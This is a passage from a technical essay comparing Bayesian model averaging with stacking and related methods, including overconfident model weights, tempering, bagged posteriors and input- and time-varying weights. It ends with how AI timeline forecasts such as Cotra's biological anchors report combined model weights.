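Yao and colleagues tested this on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, which is 0.08 nats for the model at 3 and 0.18 for the model at 4. The gap is 0.10 nats per observation, so the expected log odds between these two models pass 99 to 1 after about 46 observations, and BMA eventually puts nearly all its weight on the model at 3.

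The best blend puts about 62% of the weight on 3 and 38% on 4, which reduces the divergence from 0.08 to about 0.011. The divergence can't reach zero, because a mix of two separated bell curves is wider than either of them. Across 500 simulated data sets at each sample size, stacking had a better average log score than BMA except when the samples were extremely small.

Near-copies in the list of models can also skew BMA. Yao and colleagues fixed the sample at 15 observations and kept adding copies of the model at 4. At that sample size, the expected log odds favour the model at 3 over a single model at 4 by about 4.5 to 1. But ten copies of the model at 4, each with the same prior weight as the model at 3, together outweigh it by more than 2 to 1. Stacking's forecast didn't change, because copies add no new blends. A Bayesian could give similar models less prior weight, but would have to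 decide what counts as similar.

Stacking can outperform BMA even when the true model is among the candidates. In another simulation, the candidates were 15 regressions that used the first variable, the first two, and so on, and the largest was the true model. With enough data, stacking put its weight on the true model, but BMA did not, because the vague priors on the coefficients penalised the larger models too heavily. This is consistent with BMA's optimality, which requires the right priors as well as a true model among the candidates.

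### What a stacking weight means

Yao and colleagues used data from 3,020 households in Bangladesh to combine eight models of whether a family with an arsenic-contaminated well would switch to a safer one. A model with flexible curves got most of the weight, but a simple logistic regression got 0.09, even though the flexible model includes it as a special case. The flexible curve wobbled at very short distances to the nearest safe well, and mixing in a little of the simple model smoothed it. The 0.09 measures that contribution to the forecast, not the probability that the simple model is true.

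Yao gives a condition under which stacking weights have a probabilistic interpretation. If, for almost every observation, one model predicts it much better than the rest, then a model's weight is approximately the share of observations for which it is the best. A model that is poor overall can therefore receive weight by predicting well in one region. The model with the largest weight may be a bad choice on its own, since it can be slightly better than the others on most observations and terrible on the rest.

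The coin models don't meet this condition because their forecasts are too similar. The 0.45 model is better when the coin lands tails, which happens on half of all tosses, yet its best weight is 2/3.

The same condition gives a lower bound on how much the best blend gains over the best single model, in nats per observation:

$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; L\,(1-\rho)(1-\epsilon) - \log K .$$

Here $L$ is the margin by which the locally best model beats the others, $\rho$ is the largest share of observations on which any one model is best, and $\epsilon$ is the share on which the margin is smaller than $L$. If two models are each best on half the observations, always by at least 3 nats, a blend gains at least 1.5 − 0.69 ≈ 0.8 nats. If one model is best everywhere, the bound guarantees no gain. So it is better to combine models that fail in different places than slight variants of one good model.

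Yao also shows how stacking relates to BMA. Choosing the best blend requires some description of future data, and stacking uses the observed data, held out one point at a time. If we instead assumed that the BMA forecast correctly described future data, the best weights would be exactly the posterior model probabilities. The two methods can use the same score and the same kind of blend, and differ only in how they represent future data.

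### Replacing the list with a larger model

Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the stacking paper, sees both BMA and stacking as second best. In the blog post *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, he writes that BMA can work only if the separate models and their priors fit together into a sensible overall model. For anyone who mainly wants predictions, he suggests optimising a measure of predictive error directly, as stacking does.

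Gelman prefers *continuous model expansion*, which means writing one model that contains the listed ones as special cases and has adjustable numbers for moving smoothly between them. For the coin, this means replacing the two fixed chances of heads, 0.45 and 0.6, with an unknown chance that can take any value from 0 to 1. For a regression with many possible variables, it means keeping all of them and using a prior that pulls weak coefficients towards zero, instead of averaging over thousands of regressions that each leave some out.

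In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman concedes that averaging small models can work better than fitting the larger one if the analyst insists on uninformative priors, which give the larger model too much freedom. With an informative prior, he thinks fitting the larger model makes more sense. For incompatible models, he recommends a "supermodel" that continuously expands the original options, but adds, "Not that I always (or even usually) do this".

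The practical difficulty is inventing the supermodel. An unknown chance of heads is an obvious way to connect two coin models, but two theories of inflation might share no parameters. A mixture is always available. It assumes that each observation comes from one of the models, and estimates their shares and parameters together. Yao and colleagues tried this with three regressions, each using one of the three variables that produced the data. The mixture took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and predicted worse in samples of 4 to 50 observations. But a regression with all three variables would have been a more natural choice of larger model, because it would have contained the true model and is closer to what Gelman has in mind.

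### Weights that change with the input

Standard stacking uses the same weights everywhere, even if one model is better for young patients and another for old ones. Stacking each group separately would give small groups very noisy weights. *Hierarchical stacking*, which Yao and coauthors introduced in 2021, gives each group its own weights but uses a shared prior to pull them towards the average across groups, most strongly where data are scarce. The weights can also vary with continuous inputs. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to stars, with weights that change smoothly with a star's measured features.

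Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei (2025), in *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging*, stay closer to BMA. They assume that a single model generates the outcome at each input, but that this model can vary from input to input. A model's weight at input $x$ is the posterior probability that it generates the outcome there.

Even the prior weights depend on the input $x$, and a model's weight falls when its prediction at $x$ is nearly certain. In the paper's two-model example, the first model has a prior weight of 0.83 before the new input is considered. If it predicts an outcome at that input with 95% confidence, while the other model's confidence is 73%, its weight falls to about 0.53. At 99.99% confidence, its weight falls below 0.01. The data then update these weights, which a neural network learns to approximate.

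On California house prices, this method explained 84.4% of the variation, compared with 81.2% for ordinary BMA and 84.0% for an equal average of the models. On a credit-risk data set, it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for BMA and 67.6% for the equal average. Much of the gain over BMA on these two data sets came from avoiding concentrated weights, and only a little from adapting the weights to the input. Adaptive weights mattered more on bicycle rentals, where the method explained 79.4% of the variation, compared with 77.4% for BMA and 75.2% for the equal average.

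### Weights that change over time

Leaving out one observation from a time series lets a model learn from later observations. Presicce and Banerjee (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, avoid this by scoring only forecasts of the next period from earlier ones. They apply the method to satellite data, with models that make different assumptions about how strongly nearby places resemble each other. At each time step they compute stacking weights for every location from its record so far, and average them over locations when they need a single set. They state that these weights are not posterior model probabilities, because they are chosen to maximise a forecast score and involve no prior on the models.

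Waxman and colleagues update stacking weights after every observation, using algorithms from the mathematics of investing. One of these, Soft-Bayes, has a simple rule. If $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gave to the latest observation and $\bar p$ is the blend's probability, then

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k\left[(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{p_k}{\bar p}\right].$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives BMA. A small $\eta$ makes the steps much smaller but keeps their direction, and this changes where the weights end up. In the coin example, when the weight on the 0.45 model is 2/3, a head lowers it and a tail raises it by the same amount. If the weight drifts above 2/3, the average step brings it back down. The weight therefore stays near 2/3 when $\eta$ is small, but when $\eta = 1$ the steps are so large that their compounding matters more than their average, and the weight goes to one.

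These methods help most when the process that generates the data changes. On data from a robot arm, a version that gradually discounts old observations had an average log score of 0.73, against 0.61 for BMA. No fixed weights, even chosen with hindsight, could have scored above 0.66. On stock-market data with 100 models, the gains were much smaller. Two of the stacking algorithms scored 3.46, against 3.44 for BMA. Soft-Bayes scored only 3.31, which Waxman and colleagues attribute to the large number of models and the fairly short series.

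### Blends can concentrate too

Putting blends on the list doesn't stop the posterior from concentrating. It concentrates on one blend instead of one model. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, prove a version of this. They put a prior $\pi(w)$ on the blending weights and update it to

$$\pi_n(w) \propto \pi(w)\, \exp\{-\eta\, n\, S_n(w)\} ,$$

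where $S_n(w)$ is the blend's average error on the data and $\eta$ sets how much the data count relative to the prior. If the observations are independent, the forecasts are fixed and one blend is strictly the best, then the distribution closes in on that blend as the data grow.

For the coin models, the posterior standard deviation of the weight on the 0.45 model is about 0.1 after 1,000 tosses and 0.03 after 10,000. Berk's theorem applies to blends as it does to single models, so the posterior concentrates on the best blend. This concentration is harmless if the best blend is good, but the posterior's spread reflects only doubt about which blend is best, not whether any blend is adequate.

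Stacking also gives one model all the weight when the truth lies outside the models' range. If the true chance of heads is 0.2, every blend of the coin models forecasts at least 0.45, so the best blend puts all its weight on the 0.45 model. Stacking and BMA then make the same bad forecast, and stacking's weights are no better than BMA's for detecting the bad fit. In a simulation by Waxman and colleagues where one of the listed models was true, stacking settled on that model and predicted almost as well as BMA.

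Waxman and colleagues suggest a hybrid for someone who doesn't know whether the candidates include the true model. It runs BMA and stacking side by side, then uses BMA again to weight the two forecasts. With $K$ models and equal priors, the hybrid's total log score is never more than $\log K + \log 2$ below that of the best single model. For the two coin models this is about 1.4 nats, however many tosses there are. If the stacked blend keeps predicting better, the outer BMA shifts its weight to the blend. BMA's tendency to concentrate weight on one candidate is therefore useful once a good blend is among the candidates.

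### How many outcomes stacking needs

Stacking estimates its weights from scored forecasts, so it can fit noise when there are few forecasts. If ten tosses of the fair coin give four heads or fewer, stacking puts all the weight on the 0.45 model, and if they give six or more, it puts all the weight on the 0.6 model. It blends the two only when there are exactly five heads, which happens about a quarter of the time. Otherwise it picks a single model, often the 0.6 model, which is the worse of the two.

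The table compares four ways of weighting the two coin models. Each entry is the expected KL divergence of the next forecast from the truth, in thousandths of a nat, so lower is better. The Bayesian average over blends starts with every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Tosses seen | BMA | Stacking | Bayesian average over blends | Fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
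| 100 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

BMA beats stacking at ten tosses because its weights are not yet extreme. Stacking overtakes BMA by 100 tosses but needs roughly 400 to beat fixed equal weights. Equal weights do unusually well in this example because their forecast of 0.525 happens to be close to the true chance. If the true chance were 0.46, they would do much worse. Averaging over blends does well throughout because the prior keeps its weights moderate until there is enough data to justify moving them.

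Research on realistic models supports the same conclusion, with some disagreement about what counts as a small sample. Yao and colleagues found their leave-one-out shortcut unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) reports that stacking can perform poorly on relatively small data sets even when extreme weights are penalized. But in the simulations in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, stacking helped most when data were noisy and samples were small (50 observations rather than 100). Those simulations compared stacking with the best single candidate, which is hard to identify in noisy data, and stacking can be better than picking one model but still worse than an equal average.

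Forecasters have long known that equal weights are hard to beat, a finding they call the "forecast combination puzzle". Wadsworth and Niemi studied this puzzle with influenza forecasts in mind. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a yearly competition where dozens of teams predict flu hospitalisations, and its official forecast combines all the entries.

In 3,000 simulated epidemics, Wadsworth and Niemi combined four models to forecast infections one week ahead. With a weak prior on the weights, their method lost much of the lead it had in simpler simulations. With a strong prior pulling the weights towards equality, it had better average scores than BMA and equal weights in most weeks, although its probabilities were less well calibrated. Their method also beat BMA and equal weights on the real forecasts from the 2023–24 flu season.

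Better weights don't always improve forecasts, either. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), which combined statistical models written by a language model, BMA put nearly all its weight on one candidate and stacking spread it out, but their held-out scores were the same. And flu forecasters can score new predictions every week, whereas a particular AI milestone arrives only once.

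## How far concentrated weights can be trusted

BMA's defenders and critics agree that its weights concentrate as data accumulate, but they disagree about whether a weight near 1 reflects knowledge. It does if one of the listed models is true and the priors are right, because across many data sets, a model with a weight above 99% is then false less than 1% of the time. Yang and Zhu found that when every model is wrong, a model with a weight above 99% is often not the one closest to the truth.

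### False confidence about a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, and one model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The models are equally wrong, so no number of tosses can show that one is closer to the truth. With equal priors, the natural weight for each would be one half.

BMA rarely gives that answer. Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. With 12 more heads than tails, the odds are about 130 to 1. One model gets more than 99% of the weight unless the number of heads is within five of half the tosses.

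That window never widens, but the typical lead of one side over the other grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 32 after 1,000 tosses to 1,000 after a million. Yang and Zhu calculate that both weights stay between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27.2% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, 8.8% of those with 10,000, and 0.88% of those with a million. In the rest, BMA gives one model more than 99% of the weight, and which model gets it depends only on chance.

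Exact ties are unusual, so Yang and Zhu also replaced the 0.4 model with one at 0.42, which is slightly closer to the truth than the 0.6 model. With enough tosses, the 0.42 model gets nearly all the weight. But in 14.8% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model gets a weight above 99%. The table extends the calculation to other sample sizes.

| Tosses | Worse model above 99% | Neither above 99% | Better model above 99% | Share of confident results that favour the worse model |
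|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 79.8% | 13.6% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 14.8% | 26.4% | 58.8% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 1.5% |

At 1,000 tosses, then, a fifth of the weights above 99% go to the worse model. Yang and Zhu write that, as the sample grows, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They find that the worse model gets a weight above 99% in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

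This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If the two models are 0.4 and 0.42, the better one still gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss, so the expected log odds after 1,000 tosses are 7.4 in both comparisons. But their standard deviation is 11.5 when the worse model is 0.6 and only 1.3 when it is 0.4, because each toss changes the likelihoods of two models with similar forecasts by nearly the same factor. The worse model therefore has almost no chance of a large lead when it is 0.4.

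### Good, bad and ugly behaviour

Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally good models into three types, according to what the weights do as the data grow without limit.

In the "good" type, the weights settle on a sensible value between 0 and 1. This happens only when the models are identical or overlap. Suppose one model of a coin allows any chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, another allows anything from 0 to 1, and each treats all its values as equally likely. If the coin is fair, the weight on the narrower model settles at 5/6, because its prior is five times as dense around 0.5. Scientists rarely need to compare hypotheses like these.

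In the "bad" type, the weights never settle, and their value varies from one data set to the next. Yang and Zhu's example is a fair balance with random measurement errors. In one model the balance has a negative bias of unknown size, and in the other it has a positive bias. If both models assume the right amount of measurement error, the weight on the negative-bias model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they assume too little error, the weight is near 0 or 1 more often. The damage is limited because the best version of each model has a bias of zero, so an analyst who looks at the estimated biases will see that the two models agree.

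In the "ugly" type, one model gets all the weight in half of the data sets and none in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong but make different predictions at their best parameter values, like the coin models at 0.4 and 0.6. It can also happen when the models estimate a parameter. Yang and Zhu compared two normal distributions with an unknown mean, one assuming too wide a spread and the other too narrow. With just 100 observations, the slightly worse model got more than 99% of the weight in 5% of data sets.

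Real comparisons usually involve distinct models that are all wrong, so Yang and Zhu think this last type is the most relevant in practice.

### Certainty about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian comparisons of phylogenetic trees so often produce probabilities at or near 100%. A *phylogenetic tree* shows the order in which species split from their common ancestors. Biologists compare trees by treating each one, together with assumptions about how DNA changes, as a model of the DNA sequences of living species. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists have since analysed thousands of data sets, and many now print probabilities on a tree only where they fall below 100%, because most are 100%.

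Some of these probabilities must be misleading, because the same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees under different assumptions about DNA. One possible explanation is that neighbouring sites evolve together, so the data contain less information than the models assume. Yang and Zhu reply that the problem should then be worse in genes, where sites interact, than in the rest of the genome, but that the evidence suggests the opposite.

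They tested their own explanation with simulated DNA from four species. Some sites changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate, so every tree was part of a wrong model. The model with the true tree was only slightly less wrong than the others, because the simulation put very little time between the tree's two splits. BMA gave a wrong tree strong support, at the 99% level, in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and 16.6% of those with 10,000. An earlier editorial, *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, had described the same pattern as confidence growing faster than accuracy.

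A Bayesian can call this "user error", since the analyst left the true model off the list, and can recommend posterior predictive checks to catch it. Yang and Zhu accept that this defence may be legitimate. But biologists have spent three decades making their models of DNA richer, and the models are still wrong. Yang and Zhu also think a good method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model.

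Adding the missing hypothesis can help. For the fair coin, that means putting some prior weight on a 0.5 chance of heads. For trees, it means including a "star tree", in which all the lineages split at once. But biologists often find star trees implausible, and the resulting weights depend heavily on the star tree's prior probability.

### Weights that change with the sample

In a simulation, the researcher knows the truth and can generate as many data sets as needed. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used resampled data to look for the same instability in two published studies.

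The first concerns the Smets–Wouters model, a standard starting point for the models that central banks use to analyse policy. It describes seven economic time series, including employment, in terms of households and firms that plan ahead. In 2007 its creators compared the base version with eight variants, each with one parameter fixed. Oelrich and colleagues used the published figures to calculate a posterior probability of 0.99 for the third variant and 0.01 for the base version.

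They then built 1,000 new data sets by joining randomly chosen stretches of the original series, which keeps most of the dependence between neighbouring periods. In 35% of these data sets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but not always the same one. Five different models won at least once. The seventh variant, which had a probability of 0.00 in the original data, often had more than 0.9. Smets and Wouters themselves seem not to have taken the 0.99 very seriously, since they used the base version for the rest of their article.

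The second study used brain scans to find where sound enters a network of three regions that process speech. In data from 25 people, one region had a probability of 1.00 of being the entry point. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, a noticeable share of the new data sets gave conclusive evidence for a different region. Very few gave weak evidence either way.

Resampled data only approximate fresh data, so the percentages are rough. Still, a probability of 0.99 should indicate strong evidence, and in both studies a modest change in the sample was enough to reverse the result.

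### What makes the weights unstable

Oelrich and colleagues worked out where the instability comes from in the case of two linear regressions. Let $B_{12}$ be the Bayes factor between them, and suppose both assume the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, while the true noise variance is $\sigma_*^2$. Over repeated data sets, the variance of the log Bayes factor is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B_{12}) = r\,\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{r^2}{2}\,d , \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2} .$$

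Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the best approximations to the truth that the two models can give, and $d$ measures the flexibility that they don't share. In words, the log Bayes factor is noisy under three conditions:

- The models approximate the truth in very different ways. The first term adds up the squared differences between their best predictions.
- The models are flexible in different ways. Two regressions with 20 variables each add little noise if they have 19 in common, and much more if they have none in common.
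- The models underestimate how variable the data are. The ratio $r$ is then above 1, and it multiplies both terms.

Suppose two regressions are equally close to the truth and have the same number of variables, so the expected log Bayes factor is zero. Their best predictions differ by a fifth of the assumed noise standard deviation on each of 1,000 observations. The squared differences add up to 40, so the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 6.3 nats, ignoring the smaller second term. One of the models will then get more than 99% of the weight in about 47% of data sets. If the true noise variance is twice what the models assume, this will happen in about 61% of data sets.

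The formula doesn't include how wrong the models are. That matters only indirectly, because models that are far from the truth can also be far from each other. The statistician David Draper advised analysts to "stake out the corners" of the space of models, so that the list covers the real uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree, provided the analyst can fill in the space between the corners. They most expect overconfidence when the list is short and its models are very different.

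The Smets–Wouters variants look like an exception, since each differs from the base version only by fixing one parameter. Oelrich and colleagues suggest that this is because the models predict seven series, so small differences between models can matter a lot if they affect a combination of series that is noisier than the models assume. They cite a study of a related model in which errors in forecasting employment almost entirely determined a measure of overall forecasting accuracy, even though central banks care less about employment than about most of the other series.

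The formula covers linear regressions with known noise, and nobody has derived an equivalent for most models people use. Still, it matches the coin example, where the noise was nine times as large for models on opposite sides of the truth.

In a blog post about these results, Gelman (2024) writes that he is "almost never interested in" the probability of a model given the data. He prefers stacking for lists of separate models and ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, and he considers uniting the two an open problem.

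### What a misplaced weight costs

Unreliable weights don't always produce bad forecasts. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* compared BMA with stacking on models that nobody had checked by hand. A language model read a description of each problem and wrote 250 candidate statistical programs, and the researchers kept the ones that ran. For each of three natural hazards, the models learned from 20 US counties and predicted the expected yearly losses in 10 others. Higher scores are better.

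| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Twenty counties are very little evidence for such extreme weights. A weight that rounds to 1.000 means odds of at least about 2,000 to 1, or 7.6 nats. Losses like these vary enormously between counties, so a few counties with extreme losses could account for most of those 7.6 nats.

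The stacking weights also show that the BMA weights meant little. For flooding, the model with the highest BMA weight also ranked first in stacking. For wildfires, BMA's top model ranked second in stacking, with a third of the weight, and for hurricanes its top model got almost nothing. Yet the two methods predicted about equally well, even for hurricanes, where they relied on entirely different models.

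So concentrating the weight on one model can make little difference to a forecast if several models give similar forecasts. The evidence is too limited to conclude that concentration never hurts. The study had only ten test counties per hazard, and its version of stacking penalizes moving away from the BMA weights and approximates the held-out predictions.

How much harm a concentrated weight does depends on the question. Someone who uses the 0.6 model to forecast single tosses of the fair coin loses only 0.02 nats per toss. Someone who uses it to forecast the number of heads in the next 1,000 tosses will expect 600, give or take 15, and be badly wrong. Keeping equal weights on the 0.4 and 0.6 models wouldn't fix this, because BMA would then predict either about 400 heads or about 600. And if the question is which way the coin is biased, a weight of 0.99 expresses confidence in a bias that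 doesn't exist. Biologists face this last problem with trees, because they want to know the tree itself, not to predict more DNA.

### When the weight moves to worse models

In the coin examples, the weight eventually concentrates on the closest model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives an example where adding data at first makes the results worse.

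They gave BMA a list of regressions using the first variable, the first two, and so on, up to 50. Only the first four variables affected the outcome, so the regression with four was the best on the list. The models' only flaw was that they assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. In half of the observations, all the variables and the outcome were exactly zero, with no noise. These "easy" points lie exactly on the true line.

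As the sample grew, BMA put its weight on larger and larger models, and its predictions had large squared errors. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It recovered only at much larger sample sizes, and needed even more data when the list went up to 100 variables. When the noise really was the same everywhere, BMA did very well on the same list.

This happened because BMA was getting a better log score than the best single model. The large regressions fit the noisy points too closely and so underestimate the noise. At the easy points they all predict nearly the same value, so their average is a sharp and correct forecast. Elsewhere they disagree, which makes the average forecast wider. The average therefore roughly matches the uneven noise, which no single regression on the list can do. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. After about 90 observations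 in one run, BMA was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single model. If the models and priors were right, the chance of such a lead would be less than one in ten trillion.

This is consistent with the guarantee that BMA's total log score can't fall far behind the best listed model's. BMA can achieve this by identifying that model, but here it did so by combining models that are poor individually.

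Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. In a longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) write that "standard Bayes is just fine" for anyone who cares only about the log score. But standard Bayes fails when the goal is to estimate the average outcome well or to learn which variables matter.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose the example "evilly", and they don't prove that BMA would fail forever on an infinite list. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points had a little noise. They also cite work by Rianne de Heide, who found the same kind of overfitting in data on daily temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

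### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less influence. A *tempered posterior*, also called a power posterior, raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes's theorem:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta} .$$

A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For models without free parameters, tempering multiplies the data's contribution to the log odds by the power $\eta$. The table shows the effect when a fair coin generates the data and the two models have heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6.

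| Power | Highest chance, at any sample size, that the worse model passes 99% | Tosses until the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 for the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 16% | 620 |
| 0.5 | about 8% | 1,230 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 6,170 |

A power of 0.1 nearly eliminates false confidence, but the analyst needs ten times as much data to reach a justified conclusion. When two models are exactly tied, any fixed power only delays false confidence until there is more data. With models at 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a power of 0.1 still gives one model more than 99% of the weight in 91% of data sets of a million tosses.

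The right power depends on how the models are wrong, which the analyst doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the usual Bayesian method of learning it from the data, choosing the power that gives the observed data the highest probability, picks a value too close to 1. This happens because the method favors the blend's good log score, which caused the problem.

Their method, *SafeBayes*, removes that reward. For each of a range of powers, it goes through the data in order, calculating the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and using it to score the next one. The score is the average log loss of the individual models in that posterior, not the log loss of their averaged forecast, so bad models can't do well by cancelling one another's errors. SafeBayes chooses the power with the lowest total loss.

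In a version of the experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as it did with correct models, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the models were correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary BMA. It also has to recalculate the posterior after every observation for each power it tries (25 in these experiments).

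Jewson lists several other ways to set the power, such as matching the posterior's spread to that of the estimates across repeated samples, but notes that a single power generally can't give the right spread for every parameter. McLatchie and Fong (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, add that tempering can improve predictions in small samples but makes little difference in larger ones. Once the data determine a model's parameters precisely, a somewhat wider posterior gives almost the same forecast.

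### Averaging over resampled data

If a small change in the sample can reverse the weights, one remedy is to make many such changes and average the results. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study this method, which they call BayesBag. It applies bagging to the posterior:

1. Draw a new data set at random, with replacement, from the original observations.
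2. Calculate the posterior model probabilities as if the new data set were the real one.
3. Repeat about 100 times and average the probabilities.

Huggins and Miller prove that if two models are equally wrong, like the coin models at 0.4 and 0.6, then in large samples the ordinary weight on the first model is close to 0 in half of the data sets and close to 1 in the other half. If each resample is as large as the original data set, the bagged weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resamples are much smaller than the original, but not too small, the bagged weight approaches one half, whatever prior weights the analyst chose.

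Bagging also helps when one model is better. If the expected log odds are twice their standard deviation, BMA puts nearly all its weight on the worse model in about one data set in 50. Huggins and Miller report that the bagged weight on the worse model exceeds 90% in fewer than 7 data sets in 100,000. Their formula gives about 50 in 100,000, which is still far below the rate for BMA.

Averaging the weights over full-sized resamples makes it rarer for either model to get nearly all the weight, including the better one. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, and two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. Averaging cuts the chance that the worse model (0.6) gets more than 99% of the weight from 14.8% to about 0.1%, but it also cuts the chance that the better model (0.42) does so from 59% to about 4%.

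Huggins and Miller tested bagging on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how the sequences evolve. For each model, they found the set of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set had almost no overlap with those of the other four, so the choice of model would have determined the answer. With bagging, every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%.

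Posteriors can overlap just because they spread probability over a huge number of trees, so Huggins and Miller checked for this. The most flexible DNA model's ordinary posterior put 99% of its probability on just two trees. The bagged posteriors for the other DNA models also gave those two trees substantial probability, so bagging hadn't simply erased the information in the data.

An analyst has to choose the size of the resamples. Huggins and Miller suggest $N^{0.95}$ observations as a default, where $N$ is the size of the original data set, and $N^{0.75}$ if the models fit badly and there is plenty of data. For a data set of 1,000 observations, the resamples would have about 710 and 180 observations, respectively. Smaller resamples give steadier but less decisive weights. The method also takes about 100 times as much computing as a single analysis, but the calculations can run in parallel.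 The theory covers only independent observations. For time series, one can resample whole stretches, as Oelrich and colleagues did, but Huggins and Miller have not proved that this gives the same benefits.

A bagged weight roughly measures how consistently the data favour a model. It is no longer the probability that the model is true, even assuming that one of the models is. If one model is clearly closer to the truth than the others, its weight still goes to 1 with enough data, however bad the model is. Bagging can therefore correct false confidence about which model is closest, but it doesn't account for how good a blend of the models might be.

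Frazier and Knoblauch (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a posterior that concentrates on the true process if it is among the models, as an ordinary posterior would. If every model is wrong in a way that a blend could improve on, their posterior settles on the mix of models that predicts best and stays spread out as the data grow. They describe the remaining spread as uncertainty that more data can't remove, because it comes from the models' own errors.

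## How AI timeline forecasts have set and described their weights

A *timeline model* is a quantitative model that gives a probability distribution for the date of some AI milestone, such as the first AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The dates from published models differ by decades, so forecasters often blend the models. They can't use stacking to choose the weights, because there are no scored forecasts of a milestone that hasn't happened. Most have chosen weights by judgement, and they describe what the weights mean in quite different ways.

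### An early case for combination

By 2013, people who forecast AI knew of the difference between averaging and combining. In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) discussed a debate on the forum LessWrong about how to predict things that have no close precedent. The economist Robin Hanson favoured taking an *outside view*, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that everyone who tries this picks a different set of similar cases and gets a different answer. For new kinds of events, he preferred a cautious *inside view*, which means reasoning from how the thing works.

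Muehlhauser proposed combining several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. In his example, you are choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city using online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own liking for Asian food. You weight each by how reliably it predicts what you enjoy, then adjust the result if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. These are *pooling weights*, which are used to blend forecasts without implying that any of them is true. In a technical note, Muehlhauser said he deliberately wrote "model combination" instead of "model averaging".

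In the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, one reader mentioned Monteith and colleagues' work on BMC. Another worked out the case for blends before reading their paper, and suggested that someone unsure whether a single model is true could use a prior over blends that gives extra weight to those consisting of one model.

### Six guesses about the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. That computation can be counted in different ways, so she uses six hypotheses, or "anchors".

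The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs while growing up, and the evolution anchor on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Three neural-network anchors assume a model about the size of a brain, with a short, medium or long "horizon", which is the amount of processing the model must do before it gets feedback on its performance. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

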